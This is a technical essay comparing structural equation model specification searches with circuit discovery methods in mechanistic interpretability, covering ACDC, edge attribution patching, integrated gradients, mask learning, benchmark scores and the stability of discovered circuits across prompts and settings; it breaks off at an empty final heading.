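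An experiment is more decisive if it manipulates the right variable. Assigning X at random rules out arrows into X and unmeasured common causes of X and the other variables. It does not show whether M affects Y, Y affects M or something unmeasured affects both. Cintron and Thoemmes warn that researchers often overlook this when they interpret a randomized X as evidence for X → M → Y. In their example with the reversed arrow, X comes first in both models, so only an intervention on M or Y would reveal the direction of the arrow between M and Y.

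When an experiment is impossible, measuring another variable sometimes helps. Suppose W affects M, is unrelated to X, and is connected to Y only through M. The arrows from X and W then form an unshielded collider at M. The arrow between M and Y must point towards Y, because otherwise X and W would each also form an unshielded collider with Y at M, and the graph would wrongly imply that both are uncorrelated with Y. The theorem therefore leaves only one acyclic graph. This argument relies on the same assumption as the PC algorithm, that independence reflects a missing connection.

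Often researchers have only theory to help them choose between equivalent models. A well-supported theory can make some of the models much less plausible than others, but there may be well-supported theories for both causal directions, as there were for attitudes and behaviour. Researchers then have to judge which arguments are better, because the models fit the data equally well.

For models that differ in fitting propensity, Preacher discusses two ways to adjust the comparison. The uniform index-of-fit, which Botha, Shapiro and Steiger introduced in 1988, is the share of random matrices that the model fits no better than it fits the real data. A value near 1 means that the real data suit the model unusually well. The second method, normalized maximum likelihood, compares the best fit to the observed data with the total of the best fits to all possible data:

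NML = L(S) / ∫ L(S′) dS′

L(S) is the model's highest likelihood for the observed data S, and the integral in the denominator adds up the same quantity over every possible data set S′. A flexible model has a large denominator, so it needs a better fit to get the same score.

Both methods require the researcher to decide which data sets are possible, and that decision can change the result. Preacher used only positive correlations, which are common among psychological measures. When Falk and Muthukrishna also allowed negative correlations, the ranking of the series model and the one-factor model reversed.

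## Circuit discovery as a stepwise search over edges

The larger search family for the hospital questionnaire had 178 parameters. To find a circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers have to decide whether to keep or delete each of about 32,000 edges. The number of possible subgraphs has more than 9,600 digits, so they can test only a tiny share of them. They therefore follow a theory, test edges one at a time, or rank all the edges with an approximation, much as structural equation modellers do.

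### Searching by hand

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow common to early circuit studies. Researchers choose a task, a score and a level of detail, then patch activations, starting at the output and working backwards through the connections that matter. In their 2022 study of indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues first found the heads that copy the right name to the output. They then looked for the heads that steer this copying away from the repeated name, and for the heads that detect the repetition.

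This is respecification led by theory. The researchers worked out what one group of heads did and used that interpretation to decide where to look next. Kenny revised the model of helping similarly, freeing only parameters that made sense. The stopping rule is as loose as in SEM, because researchers repeat the cycle, sometimes with new prompts or a finer graph, until they are satisfied with the explanation.

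Researchers guided by theory can also include irrelevant components in a circuit. Conmy and colleagues re-examined a circuit that two other researchers had found by hand in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. Two of its eight heads were irrelevant on the prompts tested. With all connections among the eight heads included, the circuit had 464 edges and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.83 from the full model. An automated search found a circuit with 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33.

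Automated methods don't require anyone to explain what an edge does before the search keeps it. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the usual sequence as scoring the edges, selecting a subgraph and evaluating its faithfulness.

### Deleting edges one at a time

The automated search in that comparison was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced. It starts with the full graph G and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it temporarily removes one incoming edge by replacing the signal along that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If H is the subgraph that remains so far, ACDC makes the deletion permanent when

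KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. It then tests the next edge in the smaller graph.

On 50 prompts about indirect objects, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified in 2022. With τ at about 0.004, it kept 443 edges, including some from heads that their study had not reported. Another test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in Conmy and colleagues' version of a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, so it recovered about a quarter of that circuit.

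ACDC closely resembles the backward search of SEM but has the advantage of always being able to start from the full graph. A network runs with all its edges in place, whereas a path model with every arrow included may have no unique solution.

Other differences are less favourable. A backward search deletes the weakest candidate first and then re-evaluates the rest, whereas ACDC tests each edge once, in a fixed order. An edge that seemed necessary when tested therefore stays in the circuit even if later deletions make it useless. SEM software also re-estimates the remaining coefficients after each deletion, while ACDC keeps the network's weights fixed.

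The thresholds also mean different things. A Wald test compares an estimate with its sampling error, whereas τ is an amount of divergence, and no theory determines how large it should be. Small losses can also add up. A thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.001 would all pass a threshold of 0.0575 but together raise it by 1, more than twice the 0.44 divergence of the hand-built circuit for indirect objects.

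### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023, avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper behind CircuitKIT, give the score for an edge from component u to component v as

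score = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ.

Here xᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, x′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is the task score, such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂xᵥ measures how L responds to a small change in the input to v during the clean run. Deleting the edge changes that input by x′ᵤ − xᵤ, so the product estimates how much L would fall. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores.

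Attribution patching, like a modification index, uses a slope at one point to predict the result of a change. The index predicts the gain in fit from adding a missing arrow, while the attribution score predicts the loss from deleting an edge. Unlike attribution patching, the index also accounts for shifts in the other parameters and for sampling error. Attribution patching takes the size of the change from the corrupted prompt and keeps every other edge in its clean state.

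An attribution score is therefore more like an expected parameter change, which does not grow with the sample size. The average score likewise converges to a fixed value as more prompts are added. It estimates an effect in units of L, and there is no critical value to compare it with.

A researcher could attach a standard error to each edge's average score. Suppose an edge's score averages 0.02 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.02, so the edge might have no average effect. With 10,000, it is 0.002, and the effect is clearly real but still tiny. Méloux and colleagues point out that circuit studies seldom report this kind of uncertainty.

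One exception is an entry by Nikankin and colleagues, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which bootstrapped the prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This serves much the same purpose as a significance test. But bootstrapping cannot correct errors from the linear approximation, which persist however many prompts the researcher uses, just as misspecification error in SEM persists however large the sample.

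### Following the gradient along a path

The gradient at the clean run can mislead if the network responds very differently elsewhere. Hanna and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by combining edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean runs. One version interpolates between the two inputs, and another between internal activations.

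The nearest SEM counterpart to integrated gradients is the likelihood ratio test. A modification index extrapolates from the slope of the log-likelihood at c = 0. Adding up the slope from zero to the best value of c, while refitting the other parameters along the way, gives a rise in log-likelihood that is exactly half the drop in chi-square. Integrated gradients adds up slopes in the same way, but it changes all the inputs together, so it also has to divide the total change among them.

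### Learning a mask

A third group of methods gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its clean signal, at 0 it carries the corrupted one, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimize

divergence from the full network + λ × (sum of the mask values),

and the researcher then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. (Some versions use a different penalty for size.) A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Regularized SEM works similarly, adding a penalty on selected coefficients to the misfit F. Because the masks change together, this kind of search can find combinations of edges that one-at-a-time testing would miss.

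Choosing λ can be awkward, and Conmy and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 250. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoid the choice by drawing a random circuit size at every training step, so that a single run ranks all the components. They also prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores equal a centred form of integrated gradients. Mask learning and attribution are therefore more similar than they appear, and they differ because in later steps each score can respond to the others.

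### Two edges joined by OR

A small example shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Suppose two edges carry signals a and b into a unit whose output is

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Conmy and colleagues use this formula for an OR gate. Both signals are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Either signal is enough to produce the full output.

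If greedy deletion tests edge a first, it sets a to 0 and the output stays at 1, so it deletes a. It then sets b to 0 and the output falls to 0, so it keeps b. Testing b first would keep a instead.

The gradient at the clean run is zero for both edges because 1 − a − b equals −1 and ReLU is flat for negative numbers, so a small change in either signal doesn't change the ReLU's output. Edge attribution patching would discard both edges, and the resulting circuit would produce no output.

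Integrated gradients averages the slope of the output as both signals rise together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each signal is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each edge gets half the credit. In practice the result is a little off because researchers average over only a few points. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use five in *MIB*, a benchmark paper for interpretability methods. With five points, the formula from Seth and colleagues gives each edge 0.4.

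| Method | Result for a | Result for b | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy deletion, testing a first | Deleted | Kept | b only |
| Greedy deletion, testing b first | Kept | Deleted | a only |
| Gradient at the clean run | 0 | 0 | Neither edge |
| Gradient at the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | Both edges |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both edges |

The network is the same in every row. A learned mask has no better basis for choosing, because any two mask values that add up to 1 give the full output with the same penalty. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that one such method kept a single edge in a toy OR gate, and that the masks' starting values determined which one. The same problem arose in LISREL when several parameters tied for the largest modification index.

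Integrated gradients don't show how the edges work together, though they seem to give the fairest answer. If the unit computed AND, with f = ReLU(a + b − 1), the slope would be 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, and each edge would again score 0.5. Two edges that each added half the output would also score 0.5 each. A researcher who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether deleting one edge would leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero.

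Patching in both directions separates these cases. Chen and colleagues apply each discovery method twice, once by corrupting a clean run and once by restoring a corrupted one. They classify an edge as AND if only the corrupting search finds it, OR if only the restoring search finds it, and additive if both do.

On the prompts about Mary and John, the OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, which fits the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as ordinary ones, but removing them from the network did more damage, so they left out less of the mechanism. The labels are only approximate because they depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the corrupting search keeps many more edges than the other search, some additive edges are labelled AND.

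### Choices that the analyst makes

Even before any edge gets a score, the researcher has made decisions that affect the circuit.

| Choice | What the researcher decides | Nearest choice in SEM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which sentences and templates represent the behaviour | The population to sample |
| Granularity | Whether nodes are heads, neurons or token positions | The variables to include |
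| Corruption | How the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one | None, since the analyst does not intervene |
| Ablation | Whether to insert corrupted, average or zero activations | None |
| Metric | KL divergence, logit difference or another score | The fit function |
| Threshold | The value of τ or λ, or the number of edges to keep | The critical value or stopping rule |
| Order of testing | Which edge to try first | Which of several tied parameters to free first |

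The corrupted prompt largely determines what the search tests. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one. Conmy and colleagues had to randomize information about token positions in some corrupted inputs, because otherwise the search missed components that depended only on position.

Their tests also show that ACDC's results depend on the metric and the ablation. They compared these results with hand-built circuits using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if a search separates the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and corrupted activations. Switching the metric to logit difference lowered this to 0.59, and keeping KL divergence but replacing the corrupted activations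 with zeros lowered it to 0.54. But for a tiny transformer built to reverse lists, using zeros raised the score from 0.20 to 1.00, so no single setting was best.

Logit difference is a flawed target because a search that maximizes it leaves out the heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the score for the right name. Conmy and colleagues found subgraphs with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full network. KL divergence penalizes these subgraphs because their output no longer resembles the network's.

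Researchers can tune the order of testing, just as they can tune a threshold. Within each layer, ACDC normally tests heads with higher index numbers first. For a task about repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues reversed the order because the results were better. Index numbers within a layer are arbitrary labels, so there was no theoretical reason to prefer either order.

After the search ends, researchers still have to choose which edges to keep when they evaluate the circuit. Some keep only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues found that the second practice can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change with many of these choices, and they describe a circuit as a product of both the network and the whole estimation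 procedure.

### How the methods rank on MIB

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. It covers four language models and several tasks, including indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. One measure, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The other, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

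In the original comparison, the version of integrated gradients that interpolates between inputs did best on average. Patching each edge exactly was less reliable. On the indirect object task, it had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, a somewhat larger model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may have suffered because they could run it on only a small number of prompts, but also that testing edges separately can mispredict the effect of removing many together.

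Entrants in the 2025 shared task improved on some of these results. For GPT-2 small on indirect objects, averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 with integrated gradients alone. The entry that filtered edges by bootstrapping had CMD scores close to those of integrated gradients on most tasks, but it was much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, at 0.45 against 0.14.

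In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported first place on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. However, a method whose circuits matched the full network at every size would have a CPR of only about 1, so a score of 5.6 requires circuits that favour the right answer much more strongly than the network does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and show that their method also does well on a measure based on accuracy, which such exaggeration cannot inflate.

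CMD penalizes overshoot, so it can reverse the ranking given by CPR. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a newer method, JuntaLearner, with the circuits that Arora and colleagues released, across 12 combinations of model and task. CMD averaged about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for the released circuits, whose higher CPR came mostly from overshoot. The comparison does not directly test the winning leaderboard entry, because that entry ranked individual edges and these circuits were made of whole components.

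Neither CPR nor CMD measures whether a circuit contains the right edges. To test this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit, much as SEM methodologists generate data from a known graph. The version of integrated gradients that interpolates between activations had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. The version that had done best on average in the main comparison scored 0.71, below plain attribution patching with average activations at 0.78. Exact patching scored 0.28, below even random scores at 0.44. The method that best identified the true edges was therefore not the one that produced the most faithful circuits, though this was one model trained on one task, and the order could easily differ elsewhere.

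## How much discovered circuits change with prompts and settings

When MacCallum and colleagues repeated one search in different samples of hospital employees, the search often changed the model in different ways. Interpretability researchers now run the same kind of test on circuits by repeating a search with new prompts or settings and counting the edges the resulting circuits share.

Studies that compare circuits usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. The index also falls when circuits differ in size, so a circuit of 20 edges that lies entirely inside one of 100 edges scores only 0.2.

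*Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives a real example from networks trained further to concentrate each behaviour in fewer components. For indirect object identification, circuits from different random seeds had a median index of 0.53. But typically 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one, so the circuits differed mostly in where the search stopped adding edges.

### Resampling the prompts

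Méloux and colleagues tested edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks involved indirect objects, date ranges and subject–verb agreement. For each combination of task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap data sets from the original prompts, ran the search on each and compared the circuits in pairs. They also repeated the search on newly generated data sets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each test.

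| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date ranges | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect objects | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
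| | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap data sets. They stress that this guideline is tentative. Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on agreement meets it, and that circuit has just one edge under almost every setting they tried.

Other resampling results are also moderate. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares circuits found in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of examples. The index was 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for another behaviour.

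### How far to trust the average of 0.56

In the table, circuits seem to change less when prompts are reworded than when the data are resampled. Méloux and colleagues interpret it this way, and suggest that individual edges fluctuate while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust. The paraphrase average of 0.80 covers only five combinations. The bootstrap average for those five is 0.43, compared with 0.56 overall, so the gap is wider than the table's averages suggest.

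But a gap between the first two columns is odd, because an average over a bootstrap data set should vary about as much as an average over a fresh data set of the same size. A likely explanation is that the two tests used different prompts. Méloux and colleagues report circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full network's. For the basic Llama model on indirect objects, it averaged 0.66 in the bootstrap test and 0.15 with new data sets. Resampling could hardly cause such a difference, since the standard deviation across bootstrap data sets was only 0.05. The study's indirect-object prompts came from two sources, an existing data set and a program that generates new ones. If each test used a different source, the gap may have little to do with resampling.

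The search began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output, with no target for faithfulness. In a comparison of settings for the instruction-trained Llama model, five searches found indirect-object circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each circuit disagreed with the full network on 69% of prompts. This uniform error rate suggests that the chosen edges barely affected the output. The low overlap for this model shows that the search was unstable, but it is weak evidence about whether a better search could find a stable mechanism.

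GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task is a more informative case, because its bootstrap circuits disagreed with the network on only 11% of prompts. Their mean index was 0.67, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing 80% of their edges. That is far more overlap than chance would produce among 32,000 candidate edges, but one in five edges in each circuit is still missing from the other.

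The 0.8 guideline also needs adjusting for the number of edges. Two nine-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of exactly 0.8 and so would narrowly fail. In other cases, an index of 0.8 is barely above chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports values of 0.78 to 0.80 for repeated searches of the same network, but random choices of the same size would have scored 0.75 to 0.77. Chance overlap can be this high when a network is very sparse. If only 12 candidate edges remain, any two sets of ten must share at least eight.

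### Noise in the edge scores

Méloux and colleagues also examined the edge scores used to find circuits. On two tasks in GPT-2 small, they compared the exact effect of ablating each edge with its gradient approximation. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, while that of the approximate score was often larger than its mean.

Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of its value. That is accurate enough to separate a strong edge from a useless one. The difficulty comes at the cutoff, where the search has to choose between edges with nearly equal scores. If two edges differ by 2% and their errors are independent, a search using the approximate scores would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With the exact scores,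 it would do so about a fifth of the time. (*Certified Circuits* (2026), a paper on image models, proposes abstaining on such borderline components.)

More prompts would reduce these ranking errors but not systematic errors in the approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify one such error in integrated gradients. Their alternative, based on a quantity called conductance, follows the same path between the corrupted and clean inputs but weights each gradient by the change in activation at that step:

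integrated gradients = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)
conductance = sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change in activation at the step)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and then stays constant. The gradient of the output with respect to it is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The activation raises the output by 2, and its conductance is 2. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1, because it averages the gradient over the whole path, including the half where the activation is constant.

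Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while integrated gradients may not. To test stability, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each of the same three tasks. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, circuits based on conductance overlapped across subsets at least as much as those based on integrated gradients, and often more. Both methods used the same prompts, so the improvement came from the scoring rule.

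Stability alone is not a good reason to choose a scoring rule, since ranking edges alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked faithfulness, which was about the same for both methods.

### One template or many

A new sample of prompts usually contains the same mixture of templates as the old one. To examine variation within such a mixture, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

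This is compatible with the stable paraphrase results. A search that averages over a fixed mixture of templates can return much the same circuit every time, even if the network doesn't use the whole circuit for any one prompt. A high Jaccard index then shows that the average is stable, but it doesn't show that the network has a single mechanism for the task.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their agreement result only partly supports this. The templates formed two groups instead of each having its own circuit, so a new template might use one of the circuits already found. The result does show that researchers should report which templates they used and test the circuit on others.

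The strongest evidence for stable circuits comes from a study with one template. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether a network predicts that a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one such as "storm". They used integrated gradients on four models and chose the smallest tested circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

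They ran the search on two overlapping data sets. The first contained all the prompt pairs that the model being studied handled correctly, and the second contained only the 3,076 pairs that all four models handled correctly. In another test, they kept the original sentences but changed the possible answers from common nouns to names, dropping the final "the" so that the names would fit. The table shows how much the circuits overlapped in each comparison.

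| Model | Edges in the original circuit | Jaccard index, two data sets | Jaccard index, nouns and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

In three models, the circuits from the two data sets shared more than 90% of their edges. Qwen's figure was lower mostly because its two circuits differed in size, and 97% of the smaller one lay inside the larger. The overlap between the data sets can't explain much of this agreement, because each search used 500 prompt pairs and two random draws of that size would share only about 50. Repeating the search with three random seeds also gave values between 0.8 and 1.0.

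The circuits changed much more when the answers became names. Llama's index of 0.08 overstates the change, because the new circuit was only a twelfth the size of the old one and 94% of the new circuit's edges were also in the old one. When the circuits were the same size, the index was 0.45, which is still a large change for what most people would regard as the same ability.

Several of Punzo and colleagues' choices favoured high overlap. They searched only on prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. They also treated the connections into a head's query, key and value as one, so circuits could not differ in which of the three they included. These differences, together with the single template and the faithfulness target, make it hard to say why their circuits were so much more stable than those of Méloux and colleagues. But the results show that resampling prompts need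 not change a circuit much.

### The same circuit under different ablations

Punzo and colleagues kept their method and settings fixed. Evidence that settings matter goes back to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024). In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they kept the circuits fixed and varied how they scored them. They list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which values to insert, and whether to treat token positions separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

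Miller and colleagues' main example was the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects, which had originally recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, and the median was well above 100% when they also followed the circuit's token positions. The score fell when they inserted activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated the heads at every token position. They point out that scores above 100% or below zero would have given the original researchers much less confidence in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

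A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage of the full network's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

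Single prompts produced even stranger values, some of them tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues took the spread as a sign that the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues later found that the most extreme values tend to occur when the full network's response is close to zero, so dividing by it turns a small gap into a huge percentage. This explains the outliers but not the effects of changing the ablation.

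Those effects can reflect a real difference in what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to calculate the fraction of characters so far that are x. One edge carries only information about token positions. Setting its activation to zero destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge. Inserting the activation from another prompt preserves it, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, because positions are the same in every prompt.

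Conmy and colleagues had tested circuit searches on this transformer and on the one that reverses lists. Their searches replaced activations with ones from other prompts, but they graded the results against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. A researcher therefore has to specify the ablation before asking whether a circuit is correct.

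### Changing the search settings

Méloux and colleagues tested seven combinations of scoring method, ablation and averaging rule on the instruction-trained Llama model. They compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The index was only 0.07 for one circuit on the indirect-object task and 0.09 for one on the date-range task.

The index of 0.07 comes from circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge. The index of 0.09 comes from circuits of 28 and 10 edges that share three. The search that found the 28-edge circuit inserted average activations and summed the scores, while the search that found the 10-edge circuit inserted corrupted activations and took a median. Changing only the ablation in the first search gave a circuit of 16 edges, all of them in the 28-edge circuit, for an index of 0.57. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the switch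 to a median.

Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once when searching for circuits for a date-range task in GPT-2 small. Together, the 330 circuits they found used only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges. About half of those 464 edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only four appeared in more than 80%. The searches consistently excluded most of the network, but which of the remaining edges they included varied from circuit to circuit.

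### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) considers what such differences would mean for regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts studying the same network with the same software would submit compatible accounts.

The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Mahale took every setting from published software and registered the analysis plan before running the main search. The search combined seven scoring methods, seven ablations, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of them. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 complete sets of choices, or specifications.

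In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The failures depended heavily on the metric.

| Metric | Specifications that gave a circuit | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (the damage from removing the circuit) | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 68% |
| Sufficiency (the performance of the circuit alone) | 877 | 78% |

A fixed program converted each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a statement about where the mechanism was and how widely it was spread. The most common statement, produced for 41% of the circuits, was that the mechanism was widely distributed in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it was sparse and in the late layers. Two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Even Mahale's loosest standard for official use would require 80% of specifications to agree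 on one statement.

The circuits themselves had a median overlap of 4%, but they ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale's counts imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. The overlap index for such a pair cannot exceed 0.04, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. The median therefore reflects differences in size as much as differences in which edges the searches selected.

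Circuit size also affects the statements, partly because they mention it. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs with different statements fell from 73% to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 42% of pairs, so the searches had found something real. The 27% and 42% figures both include many very large circuits, which always produced the same statement because they reached so much of the network. Analysts who report small circuits have good reason to worry, because 45% of pairs of ten-edge circuits disagreed, compared with 73% for random ones.

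Before controlling for size, Mahale had found the opposite, with random circuits agreeing slightly more often than discovered ones. This happened because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component, so all such circuits produced the same statement. Mahale reports both comparisons and treats the one without the size control as an artefact.

Requiring everyone to use the same metric reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%, while fixing any other single choice left it at 70% or more. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, but sampling could still matter, because differences in the other choices are enough to keep disagreement high even when analysts share a sample. Méloux and colleagues tested the effect of sampling directly by varying the sample and holding everything else constant.

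The 73% also doesn't estimate how often real analysts would disagree, because it gives each surviving specification equal weight. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the circuits, although it was one of four metrics. Real analysts often copy settings from earlier work, so they would probably agree more often, but that agreement wouldn't make the settings right. The results cover one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

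### Which problems SEM had already met

SEM methodologists documented variation from sampling more thoroughly than any other problem. Their main remedy is a larger sample, which is much easier to collect from a network than from a hospital, but a larger sample of prompts still covers only the templates the researcher has chosen.

SEM researchers had also encountered approximation errors. In Kenny's example, chi-square fell by more than twice what the modification index had predicted. Refitting the model after each change exposes such errors. Attribution patching, however, normally scores all the edges once, in the intact network, so a mistaken score can go uncorrected and affect the final circuit.

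SEM offers precedents for only some of the problems caused by analysts' choices. Green and Thompson had already shown how much results depend on the search family, and thresholds and stopping rules caused similar problems in both fields. The choice of ablation has no close precedent in SEM. Two analysts who choose different ablations may get different circuits because they have set the network different tasks, in which case both circuits can be correct. Makou and colleagues also raise the possibility that circuits with different edges sometimes carry out the same computation.

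## Different circuits and algorithms that fit one network equally well

If two searches of the same network return circuits with few edges in common, one circuit may be wrong, or both may describe the same computation in different ways. Nobody can test every possible circuit in a language model, but it is feasible in a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues ran this exhaustive test in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), before their work on resampling prompts.

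### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1. They then explained the network in two ways that are also used on larger networks.

One method was to start with circuits, listing every subnetwork that could carry a signal from the inputs to the output and running each one alone, with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. The next step was to interpret each perfect circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, working forward from the inputs. A gate was consistent with a neuron if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate should output 1 from those where it should output 0. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

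The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers took two formulas for XOR and tried every mapping from their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They kept the mappings with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, then removed those that were redundant versions of others. This left 159 minimal mappings, including some for each formula, so the interventions did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

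### How different the explanations are

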